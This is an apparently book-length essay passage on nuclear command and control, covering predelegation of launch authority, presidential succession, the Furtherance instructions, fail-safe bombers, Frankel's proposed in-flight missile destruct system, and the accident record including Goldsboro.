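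In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested relieving the time pressure instead of adding people. The president could order a response that begins only after a few hours, and cancel it if the warning proves false. This would help a president who is unsure of the facts but would not restrain one who is sure and wrong, because the same person would hold the power to cancel.

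None of these proposals has become law, though Markey and Lieu have reintroduced their bill in later Congresses. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites American doctrine that still defines nuclear command as authority exercised by the president. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was more concerned about the information a president acts on. He warned that AI in intelligence and warning systems could give leaders false confidence in a mistaken picture of events, and that they may have no time in a crisis to ask how the AI had shaped it. A defence secretary and an attorney general asked to sign would be relying on the same information.

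## Who may use nuclear weapons if the leader cannot be reached?

For most of the Cold War, American planners worried about decapitation, an attack that would cut off the nuclear forces from the one person who could order their use. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*, from the National Security Archive, a private research group, describes a secret study by the Joint Chiefs' historians. Earlier analyses had found that high-altitude nuclear explosions could paralyse communications and cut the warning of an attack to as little as seven minutes. Explosions could also destroy the president's helicopters and airborne command post. According to a 1978 study quoted by Feaver and Geers, a president who was in Washington when the attack came could command the forces until it killed him or try to escape and survive, "but not both".

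American officials did not know whether the Soviet Union planned such an attack. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, from about 1980, says there was no recent direct evidence for an intercontinental war, but describes a major strike that spared American leaders as highly unlikely. It also rejects the possibility of a strike on the leaders alone, because that would not have achieved Soviet aims. A successor would therefore probably have had damaged forces and very little time.

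To prepare for losing contact with its leader, a state can try to keep a lawful successor alive or let command pass down the military hierarchy. It can also authorise commanders in advance, leave them sealed instructions, or build a system that responds automatically.

### Finding another president

Under American law, the presidency passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet members in the order their departments were founded. Feaver and Geers think this process is too slow for a nuclear war, which could kill most of these people or cut them off almost at once.

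President Carter nevertheless tried to make succession work. The Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (1980) contains his order for a system that could support at least five possible successors by 1984 and ten by the late 1980s. Officials also had to find ways to locate these people, communicate with them and determine which of them was president.

Planners struggled to find a place where a leader would be both safe and able to govern. A president might not be able to board a submarine in time, and the submarine would risk revealing its position if it joined the warning networks. Convoys that never stopped moving were also hard for an enemy to locate, but it was difficult to run a government from them. In the planners' rough comparison, the best value came from moving successors at random between buildings such as motels, schools and armouries, with a few portable communications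 teams for each.

Feaver and Geers use the term devolution for letting command pass down the military hierarchy, which would be quicker. The secretary of defence would replace the president as commander, followed by the next most senior officer, and so on. Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would agree to this or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. The people in command would also soon differ from those the law recognised.

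*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes from a 1964 briefing of President Johnson. According to the notes, if nobody could find the president or vice president, power was to go to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. There was no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

### Eisenhower's instructions

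With predelegation, commanders don't have to find a new president, because they act on authority the old one gave in advance. Eisenhower began with air defence. In April 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft under specified conditions.

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. It covered sea attacks and nuclear attacks on the United States, and attacks on American forces abroad. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* records that the authorisation would not take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. These steps took until late 1959.

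James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft in 1958 and found it difficult to say what counted as an attack. The draft defined one as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat, but its examples included a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. He noticed that commanders could strike attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, which with long-range weapons might amount to retaliation described as defence.

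Eisenhower also worried about the wording. Burr (2001) reports in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that Eisenhower thought delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that speed might require it. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also had the Pentagon brief the commanders so that they would all understand the document the same way.

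The finished instructions applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances" did not allow a decision by the president or a successor. They described large attacks in order to rule out a nuclear response to a border skirmish. They mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas, so the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons if Soviet tanks had overwhelmed his troops.

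McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the rules in September 1964. By then they allowed the following, according to the National Security Archive:

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approach, or submarines are about to launch missiles at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting the president |
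| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad, and the commander cannot reach the president or must act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States and nobody can reach the president | Order an attack on Soviet territory, if he heads SAC |

In the last two cases the commander first had to make every effort, consistent with preserving his command, to consult the president. The SAC chief also needed confirmation of an attack. The published part of the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* refers to a nuclear attack that has occurred, confirmed by procedures the president had approved, at a time when SAC cannot communicate with the Joint Chiefs.

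It is less clear how far down the authority went. The 1957 authorisation let it pass to commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. Eisenhower later insisted that even an army commander in Europe should not receive it without his specific approval. According to a 1977 NZPA press report, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg claimed that some officers as junior as majors had it. The declassified rules don't support this, but practice may have been looser. Communications between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii regularly failed for part of the day, and the commander there, Admiral Harry Felt, reportedly passed his authority to the next level down for similar emergencies.

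The public did not know about any of this. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, raised the subject during the campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

### The "Furtherance" changes

By 1964 the standing instructions had the code name Furtherance. In October 1968 Clark Clifford, the new defence secretary, told Johnson that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the instructions required commanders to carry out a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied whichever country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

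Clifford proposed three changes, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting With Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford* (1968). Commanders could retaliate against only one of the two countries, and with less than a full attack. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive two documents instead of one, the second a reference guide to American nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

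The main war plan had changed several years earlier to let a president spare any country on the target list. Burr infers that nobody had written a similar exception for China into Furtherance. For several years, then, commanders acting for a dead president apparently had no instructions to spare China, although the president could have done so while alive. A president giving an order on the day can take account of such a change, but instructions written in advance have to be revised, and very few people knew that these existed.

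Gerald Ford put emergency instructions of this kind into effect on 9 August 1974, the day he replaced Nixon, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and that the government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the provisions. No published document shows how much of that plan was carried out, and war planners were still debating predelegation in the 1980s.

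The public does not know whether any predelegation exists today. In 1998 a White House official refused to discuss it, while unnamed sources said that some elements survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. This evidence is weak and nearly thirty years old. Burr thinks that plans to keep successors alive may have replaced predelegation.

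### A commander who can act alone

Feaver and Geers make a serious case for predelegation. It lets a force respond after a decapitation strike, so an enemy gains less by attempting one. It is on firmer legal ground than devolution, because commanders carry out orders that an elected president has given. The president can make the conditions as narrow as he likes and retake control when communications return. Predelegation also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive every possible attack would be ruinously expensive, if anyone could build it.

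Feaver and Geers's main objection is that a commander with predelegated authority will necessarily be able to make an unauthorised use look authorised to everyone further down the chain. The commander has to be able to act when every link to the political leaders is gone. If the code for a PAL exists only in Washington, the authority is useless, so the commander must already have everything that goes into a valid order. The crews who receive the order can check whether it is authentic but not whether the president is dead, so an order from this commander will pass their check either way.

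Giving a commander advance authority to use nuclear weapons bypasses most of the protections against unauthorised use. Coded locks still stop a thief, and two launch officers still restrain each other, but both officers would obey an order that looked genuine. The president's conditions bind only the commander, who also decides whether they have been met. Any check strong enough to stop a disloyal commander could also stop a loyal one when the country needs him to act. If a second commander had to agree, the attack might kill one of the two and leave the force unusable. If the crews needed independent proof that the president was dead, an enemy could stop them from firing by blocking that proof.

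The system therefore depends heavily on the commander's integrity. Feaver and Geers consider the risk tolerable if commanders keep strictly to the terms of their authority, and Eisenhower was confident that his would. No American commander ever used a nuclear weapon under this authority. But General Curtis LeMay, who had led SAC for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The published parts of Eisenhower's instructions did not allow this. LeMay may have been boasting, but anyone designing a system that relies on a commander's restraint has to take such remarks seriously.

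The case for delegating authority was strongest for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down bombers. Commanders would have had only a few minutes to use them, and most would have exploded over the United States or Canada. An unauthorised shot would have been terrible, but less likely to start a wider war than a strike on Soviet territory. Eisenhower called the use of nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter". The case was weaker where American forces were defending allies, because the weapons would have exploded over the allies' territory.

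Political leaders also have to understand what they have delegated, and Feaver and Geers warn that leaders' understanding of military doctrine can drift away from that of officers. Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, gives an example from 1961. After the military assured McNamara that the nuclear forces were reliable, safe and secure, he sent an assistant to check. The assistant found, among other things, that civilians almost completely misunderstood the system of nuclear alerts.

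### Sealed letters and automatic retaliation

A government also has to decide how much to reveal about predelegation. It deters only enemies who know about it, but an enemy who knows the details may find a way to defeat it. Britain's answer is the letter of last resort, whose existence is public but whose contents are secret. In this handwritten note, the prime minister tells the commander of a missile submarine what to do in a nuclear war. The letter normally stays locked in a safe and is presumably destroyed unread at the end of a tour.

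An enemy therefore can't count on British submarines holding their fire after London is destroyed, even if the prime minister's letter orders the commander not to fire. The prime minister still has to choose without knowing who will attack or why. The letter also doesn't address Feaver and Geers's main objection. If the crew can carry out the instructions without another message from London, they already have what they need to fire, and the letter only gives instructions on whether to do so.

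The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West. Feaver and Geers say it provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. Published accounts disagree about how much of this would have happened without human approval.

A fully automatic system would remove the risk of a disloyal commander, but also the chance that a loyal one might notice something was wrong. The decision to launch would then depend entirely on the sensors and the conditions the designers had chosen. Signs of actual explosions are better evidence of an attack than a warning of incoming missiles, but an explosion might still be an accident, a possibility reflected in the Furtherance instructions by 1968.

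### Delegating early in a crisis

Smaller nuclear powers may face more pressure to delegate, because their commanders and communications are often easier to destroy. Every state gives commanders the ability to use the weapons at some point, which can be anywhere from peacetime to late in a war, and Narang (2020) links the timing to the state's strategy. A state that waits keeps tighter control but runs a greater risk that the order to hand over the weapons or their codes will never arrive.

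Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that delegating launch authority early in a crisis is particularly dangerous because more people can then use the weapons while frightened and poorly informed. Nuclear weapons may be used even if neither side has formally crossed a line the other had declared. A local commander may carry out a government's threats while that government is still trying to negotiate.

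Arceneaux points out that a state has a reason to use its weapons first if it thinks it is about to lose its command system. An opponent that sees the state preparing to delegate launch authority may want to attack before it finishes, so delegation meant to make a decapitation strike pointless could provoke one. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) likewise connects vulnerable command systems with the risky steps that states may take to protect their arsenals.

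Arceneaux sees such problems in Russia, China and North Korea, though all three keep their arrangements secret. Outsiders can do little to redesign another country's command system. Arceneaux recommends strengthening deterrence in the near term and pursuing limited arms control agreements in the longer term.

### From missiles to computer networks

Feaver and Geers wrote their history of predelegation partly to find out whether the practice should apply to cyber conflict. In both cyber conflict and nuclear war, they think, attacks can be very fast and often come as a surprise, and few political leaders understand the technology. If only the president could authorize a response, it would often come after the damage was done.

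Even a commander authorized in advance may respond too slowly. Nuclear planners feared an automatic response, but Feaver and Geers think some automation is inevitable in cyber defence because an attack may finish before anyone has looked at the evidence. They find this acceptable as long as the automated actions are defensive. A serious counterattack usually takes long enough to prepare that there is time to ask for permission.

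Two differences from nuclear war weaken the case for delegating the authority to launch cyberattacks. The source of a cyberattack is often hard to identify, whereas a ballistic missile can usually be traced to the country that launched it. Cyberattacks also do far less damage than a nuclear war, and the damage is sometimes reversible. Leaders accepted the dangers of nuclear predelegation because the alternative might have been national destruction. Feaver and Geers think cyberattacks do not yet justify a similar risk.

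Defence avoids much of this problem, because a defender can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it. Network administrators already do this on their own authority. In 2008, after someone put malicious code into American military networks with a flash drive, the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide without being certain who was responsible. Such a measure is inconvenient, but it doesn't hit an innocent country. The same distinction may help decide who should be delegated the power to stop an AI system.

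If blocking can't stop an attack, Feaver and Geers suggest stronger steps. Military defenders might first end only the malicious process on the attacking computer. If that failed, they might shut down the whole machine, which is riskier because the computer may also support a hospital or another essential service. The defenders would notify the computer's administrator and the national police during the operation, and they would need to positively identify the attacker before any significant retaliation.

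They also warn that predelegated authority may not stay limited to defence. American nuclear predelegation came to include retaliation against the Soviet Union and China, and they expect authority to use cyber weapons to spread more easily because those weapons are less destructive.

### Giving the authority back

Eisenhower's instructions were valid only until the commander could communicate with the president or a successor. Feaver and Geers accept this in theory but expect it to be difficult in a fast-moving war. Communications may return for a few minutes and then fail again. Under devolution, this could produce several "presidents", each of whom took command while out of contact with the others. Predelegation is better in this respect because the commander never claims to be president and knows that the authority is temporary.

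The commander still has to confirm that a caller is the president. The caller may be a cabinet member he has never met, speaking from a motel, while another official elsewhere claims the same office. If he obeys too readily, an impostor could stop or redirect the response, but if he demands too much proof, he may keep fighting a war the lawful president is trying to end. Carter's directive addressed part of this problem by calling for procedures to identify successors and establish their legal claim.

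The commander may have used the authority by the time the president is back in charge. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to alert the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. A president who regained contact in time could still recall the aircraft, but could not recall a missile.

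## Can a nuclear strike be stopped once it is under way?

The coded locks and the two-person rule apply before a weapon is on its way. A smaller group of measures, for halting an attack that has already begun, is the nearest nuclear precedent for an emergency stop. Bombers had such a measure from the late 1950s, but measures for missiles have only been proposed.

### Bombers that turned back by default

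SAC's bombers were easy targets on the ground, so it wanted them in the air at the first sign of an attack, even though the sign might prove false. Its solution was the "fail-safe" procedure, later called positive control. Crews flew towards their targets but turned back at an assigned point outside enemy territory unless they received a further coded order to go on.

The bombers therefore didn't need a message to turn back. If the alarm was false or the radio failed, they went home. This weakened the always side of the dilemma, because they would also have gone home if a genuine attack order hadn't got through. In principle, an enemy could have stopped an attack by blocking the radio signals.

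General Thomas Power, who headed SAC from 1957 to 1964, wanted to keep some armed bombers in the air at all times. According to the National Security Archive, he saw them as insurance against an attack on their bases once the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* is partly about the crew of one such bomber. It also shows that the fail-safe procedure protects only until the bombers receive the order to go on. After that, stopping them requires a recall message to reach every aircraft, and in the film one bomber doesn't receive it because its radio is damaged.

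The National Security Archive notes that intercontinental missiles could not be kept under positive control, because nobody could recall them after launch. The last chance to stop a Minuteman came before its engine ignited. One war plan had a squadron's missiles leave at intervals over as much as half an hour. In 1961 the U.S. Air Force committee on Minuteman safety saw some reason for being able to interrupt the sequence, in case word came that the war plan was the wrong one or that the first missile or two had been launched by mistake. The committee was recommending switches that would keep the missiles disabled until a launch centre enabled them, and including a way to interrupt the sequence would be little extra trouble.

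The engineers who proposed the switches had to decide what would happen if a launch centre lost contact with its missiles. A fail-safe design would have left the missiles disabled, so a single explosion could have put ten of them out of action. The engineers chose a "fail-enabled" design, in which missiles that lost contact became ready to accept a launch order. Losing contact would therefore have removed one of a missile's safeguards, whereas it would have made a bomber return home.

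### Why only test missiles carry destruct charges

Engineers know how to build a missile that blows up on command, because they do it for test flights. An officer watches the flight and can destroy a missile that strays off course. The physicist Frankel (1990) mentions in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that one officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile on its third test. Another officer destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the explosion that wrecked the shuttle.

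Wrongly triggering the charge during a test destroys one missile and loses some data, but in a war the same mistake could leave a country unable to respond. SAC refused to put the charges on operational missiles for this reason, according to *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes Schlosser's explanation that SAC feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight.

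Allen and Levin also take from Schlosser General Power's objection that a recall or self-destruct device would create a "fail-disable potential", which people with inside knowledge could use to "dud" the weapon, or make it fail. They don't give the date or occasion of the remark. It is consistent with SAC's treatment of the Minuteman locks, which also suggests that SAC worried more about missiles failing to fire than about missiles firing when they shouldn't.

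Power's objection is strong because a stolen destruct code might ruin hundreds of missiles within minutes, whereas a mechanical fault usually ruins one. A lock that disables its weapon after too many wrong guesses carries a similar risk, but an intruder has to reach each weapon to exploit it, while a radio signal could reach the whole force. An enemy who had the code would have a reason to strike first and would keep the theft secret until the war, so the owner might not find out in time.

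### An agreement to destroy stray missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union had, in a sense, already promised to do what SAC refused to prepare for. In the Accidents Agreement of 30 September 1971, each agreed to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon would also immediately make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

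Frankel thought this remarkable, because in the decades that followed, the United States deployed nothing that could divert or destroy a nuclear-armed missile in flight. The American arms control agency left the clause out of its summary of the treaty, and most books on arms control ignored it. A government lawyer could answer that the clause requires a country to make an effort with the means it has, not to build new ones. The clause also covers accidents on the ground, where a country can do a good deal. But if a missile were on its way to a city, a country without equipment to stop it could do little more than make a telephone call.

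### Frankel's design

Frankel proposed a destruct-after-launch system, which would let a country destroy its own missile in flight with a coded signal. The physicist Richard Garwin had already discussed the idea in 1979. Frankel worked out how each stage might operate, from launch until the other side is convinced that the danger has passed.

A country would need to know immediately about every launch of its own missiles, and in 1990 the United States had only part of this ability. Radars near the missile fields or sensors near the silos could report a launch from land. Early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, were already in position to detect American launches as well as Soviet ones, including launches from submarines. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for the satellites to detect, so Frankel suggested fitting them with a small transmitter to signal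 their launch. The signal could be delayed because cruise missiles fly for hours, and the delay would avoid revealing the position of the ship or aircraft that had fired.

Someone would then have to decide whether the launch was unauthorised. Frankel reasoned that only people entitled to order a launch can say which launches they did not order, so the same people must control the destruct signal. He drew two rules from this:

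- Where a level of command has no authority to decide on a launch, different people must carry out launching and destroying.
- If the authority to launch passes legally to a lower level, the authority to destroy must pass to that level too.

Without the rule for passing authority down the chain of command, a commander lawfully responding to a decapitation strike might fire missiles that nobody still alive could call off.

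Satellites would relay the destruct signal, because most missiles would be beyond the horizon by then. To show that this needed no exotic equipment, Frankel assumed that 50 different codes of 32 bits (ones or zeros) would each be sent six times over ten minutes, with long gaps. The gaps leave about one minute of transmission, so the rate is 50 × 32 × 6 ÷ 60, or 160 bits a second. He calculated that a satellite in a high orbit with a dish 40 centimetres wide would need about 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses. Most of the cost would come from launching satellites and fitting receivers to the missiles or their warheads.

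A missile in space is easier to reach than the submarine that launched it, which may be too deep to receive much data. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were implacably opposed to PALs, which lock the weapon. They were also very uncomfortable with destruct devices, mainly because these might make the weapons less reliable, but they somewhat preferred them to PALs if forced to choose. A destruct device would not stop a captor from using a stolen weapon by other means, though, and Frankel admitted that putting PALs on the Navy's weapons would be much cheaper.

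The easiest way to stop a missile would be to send a signal that disarms its warhead. Frankel decided this was not enough on its own because the target country would still see a warhead coming and might retaliate before it landed. He considered blowing up the missile while its engines were still burning, with the kind of charge used on test flights. If this happened early enough, the target country's radars might never detect the missile. But the engines burn for only about five minutes, and learning of the launch and deciding what to do could easily take longer.

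Frankel therefore expected most missiles to be destroyed in space, between the end of powered flight and re-entry. The owner would tell the target country the missile's exact time, position and path, over a line like the Moscow–Washington hotline, so that the country could watch the destruction. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, but a dishonest government could stage one that left the warhead intact. Frankel saw a very small nuclear explosion as better proof, because satellites could detect its X-rays. This is the least attractive part of his design, because the 1963 test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, and a warhead that can be set off by radio creates a new danger of accidental or unauthorized detonation, the "never" side of the dilemma.

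A cruise missile could show more simply that it was harmless. After receiving the signal, it could disarm itself, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, and climb to a height where others could see it.

Time would be tight in some cases. Allen and Levin put the flight from the United States to Russia at about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and about half that for one launched from a submarine. The warhead descends in roughly the last minute, and hot gas around it blocks radio signals for most of that time. If transmission takes the ten minutes that Frankel allowed, about 19 minutes remain for detection and decision with a land-based missile, but only about four with a submarine's. A stronger transmitter, of about 120 watts, could send the same codes in one minute.

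Unlike the bomber procedure, Frankel's system would also let the strike continue if the signal did not arrive or the satellite was out of action.

### Guessing a code and stealing one

Power's objection depends on whether an enemy could send the destruct signal. Frankel's code would be a random number stored in advance in both the missile and a control centre, and the missile would accept only a limited number of tries. A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An enemy with 100 tries would have a 100/2³² chance of success, or about 2 in 100 million. Even against 1,000 missiles, each with a different code, the chance of destroying at least one would be only about 2 in 100,000.

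Interception is a more realistic danger, because the military would have to change the codes periodically and send the new ones from the missiles to the control centres. Frankel proposed hiding each new code with a second random number, a key that both ends already have. In his example the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The sender writes a 1 wherever the two have the same digit and a 0 wherever they differ, which gives 010011. The sender can transmit this number over an insecure line, because it is meaningless without the key. The control centre compares it with the key in the same way and recovers 011010. The method is secure as long as the key is random and secret and nobody uses it twice.

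Limiting the number of tries does not stop someone who steals the key or the code from a place that holds them, because a stolen code works on the first try. A longer code is harder to guess but just as easy to copy. The codes also have to be ready for use within minutes, so officials cannot store them where they would take too long to reach. Power was worried about people with inside knowledge, and calculating the odds of guessing a code is of little use in assessing the threat they pose.

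### Splitting the code and switching off the device

Frankel thought theft of the codes at a single missile field would be tolerable, since they would cover only a small part of the arsenal. The danger is greater higher up the chain of command, where one building may hold the codes for many missiles. He suggested several storage centres, each holding the codes for only some of the missiles, so that a spy at one of them could not disarm the country.

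He also suggested splitting each code among centres, in such a way that some of the pieces are enough to rebuild it. Suppose that each centre has a 10% chance of being out of reach when the country needs it, and a 1% chance of losing its piece to a spy. (These figures are invented and treat the centres as independent.)

| Arrangement | Chance the owner cannot send the code | Chance a spy gets the code |
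|---|---|---|
| One centre holds the whole code | 10% | 1% |
| Two centres, both needed | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three centres, any two enough | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two centres to act together is more secure but less reliable than using one, as with the split codes for the early mechanical locks. Requiring any two of three centres is both more secure and more reliable than using one. This is one of the cases where good design eases the always/never dilemma instead of reducing one risk by increasing the other. The improvement is smaller if one spy has access to several centres or one attack can destroy several.

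Even so, some risk of theft would remain. McGeorge Bundy told Frankel that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk". To give that assurance, Frankel added a disable code, which permanently switches off the destruct device. The device would be on in peacetime and in a crisis, when an unauthorised launch is the greater worry. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on war, they would send the disable code, before the launch order if they liked, so that a stolen destruct code would no longer work.

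The disable code answers Power's objection better than anything else in the design, but once it is used, nobody can stop the missiles, even if the leaders have been misled or the enemy offers to surrender. Someone who steals the code can also remove the emergency stop before an unauthorised launch.

It is harder to decide who should hold the destruct code when the president is out of reach. Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command even if the launch codes have passed to a lower level. This would protect against a commander who misuses predelegated authority. Such a commander can make an unauthorised order look genuine to every crew below him, and if he alone also held the destruct code, he would be unlikely to use it to stop his own strike. But a president who was in fact alive and had kept a copy of the code could destroy the missiles in flight, which no control on launching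 can do.

If the disable code is kept at the top, though, perhaps nobody can send it once the president is dead. A loyal commander would then have to fire missiles whose destruct devices were still on, and an enemy with stolen codes could bring them down. Giving commanders the disable code solves this problem, but it lets a disloyal commander make his own launch irreversible. Frankel's rules do not settle the choice. He expected aborts to be needed mostly when there was no all-out attack and communications still worked, and his design is strongest in that case.

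### Launching first and deciding later

Frankel saw another use for the device in launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after a warning of attack but before the enemy's weapons land. Its supporters think it deters an enemy from trying to destroy missiles in their silos. Frankel doubted that an enemy would believe the threat, because leaders would have so little time to decide. He thought a destruct device would make it more believable, because leaders could launch some of the missiles and use the flight of about 20 minutes to find out whether the attack was real.

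The argument still matters because the Minuteman force stayed on hair-trigger alert after the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive's (2019) history of launch on warning and its critics. Allen and Levin count about 400 missiles ready to launch in 2024.

A leader who believes that a launch is reversible has less reason to avoid one. Frankel admitted that a president might use the ability to abort to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but replied that the history of the previous 40 years hardly made this realistic. That reply is weak because no president in those 40 years could abort a missile, so their caution is little evidence of how they would have behaved if they could.

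The other side would also see the missiles coming and have to decide how to respond, perhaps with only a promise that they would be destroyed before they arrived. If it fired back with missiles that had no destruct device, and the president then aborted, only the American missiles would be destroyed. Winnefeld proposes a delayed response, which a president could cancel before anything left the ground. This would also give time to check a warning, with much less danger of provoking a real attack.

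The risk is smaller if leaders treat the device only as protection against accidental and unauthorised launches. But the hardware would not prevent other uses, because it would destroy a missile the president had launched as a bluff just as well as one launched by a rogue officer.

### No deployment

Frankel found no official study of the idea in the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors. He also asked officials at the Pentagon and senior members of past administrations. He could have missed a secret study, but Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, did not recall one either. Frankel called on the American and Soviet governments to begin parallel studies that included independent experts as well as the people already responsible for nuclear safety. He also proposed that the two countries share the relay satellites, each with its own sealed equipment on board, since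 each country would be safer if the other could destroy its own stray missiles.

More than thirty years later, John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, wrote that the United States still could not recall or deactivate a missile in flight. They said officials had deliberately left out such a capability for fear of electronic sabotage, and they mentioned no official study or trial of it since Frankel's article. They want the Pentagon to build an abort link into Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman missiles.

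Allen and Levin base their case on advances in radio and encryption since the original decision. Satellite navigation signals already carry about 50 bits a second, fast enough to send a 32-bit code in less than a second. The link would carry signals only to the missile, and the military could set its codes just before launch, which would leave a thief less time. Allen and Levin accept that this assumes nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics during manufacture, and they propose stronger protection for the supply chain. They argue that an enemy who saw the design would still lack the key, which addresses the fear of outside hackers better than Power's worry about insiders. They would give the president the power to abort, but they do not discuss who else would hold the keys or what would happen to them if the president died.

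## Have the nuclear controls worked?

As far as the public knows, no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident or without authority in 81 years. There is hardly any record of whether the controls meet the "always" requirement, that weapons work when properly ordered. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, came before coded locks, missile crews and warning networks existed, and nobody has ordered one since. Evidence that the weapons would work comes from exercises and test flights.

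### What 81 clean years can show

If the risk of an accidental or unauthorised detonation is the same every year, and the years are independent of each other, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹, where *p* is the yearly risk. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%, which is the upper limit on the yearly risk at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate the world could expect a detonation roughly every 28 years, and the record doesn't rule this out. If the yearly risk were 1%, the chance of 81 years without a detonation would still be 44%.

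Neither assumption is realistic. Arsenals grew from a few bombs to tens of thousands of weapons and then shrank, and for much of the 1960s American bombers carried complete hydrogen bombs around the clock. The 3.6% is still roughly right as a limit on the average yearly risk, but the risk could have been much higher in some decades, and the average is a poor guide to the risk today. The years are also not independent. A design fault stays in a bomb until somebody finds it, so ten years without an accident with the same faulty bomb are much weaker evidence than ten separate trials. The record may also be biased, because an accident that started a general nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

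American officials have still relied on the clean record. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a 1987 history of weapons safety by R. N. Brodie of Sandia. In a formal review in the mid-1970s, reviewers could not predict when some kinds of accident would cause a detonation, or even show how unsafe a given weapon was. Because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, senior officials decided they could continue with studies and improve safety gradually as better weapons arrived. By the same arithmetic as above, thirty years without an accidental detonation are consistent with a yearly risk of up to 9.5%. Sandia's experts found the officials' attitude disturbing and named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons remained a concern.

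### Two bombs at Goldsboro

In August 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental detonation with the new sealed weapons "approaches zero". On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Either could have exploded with about 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

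In both bombs, the break-up pulled out safety pins and set off steps towards arming that normally required a person. The first bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact, and an arming switch in the "safe" position stopped it from detonating. Parker Jones, who ran Sandia's weapons safety department, wrote in a 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, Connecticut Public (2013) reported when the memo came out. Jones also noted that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). In one sense the controls worked, since the switch did what its designers intended, but the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents.

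The second bomb fell without its parachute, so it missed a later step in the arming sequence. Its switch had also been on "safe" in the aircraft, but the impact turned it to "armed" and damaged contacts in the switch that the bomb needed to detonate. The second bomb was therefore not close to exploding, but the safeguard that stopped the first bomb from detonating had failed in the second, and the switch still blocked detonation only because it was damaged.

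### Multiplying the barriers

After several accidents in the 1960s, a review of safety policy limited the risk of an accidental detonation to one in a million a year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. Experience could never confirm that an arsenal meets this limit, because reaching 95% confidence would take about three million years without an accidental detonation. Designers instead have to base their case for safety on the parts of the weapon.

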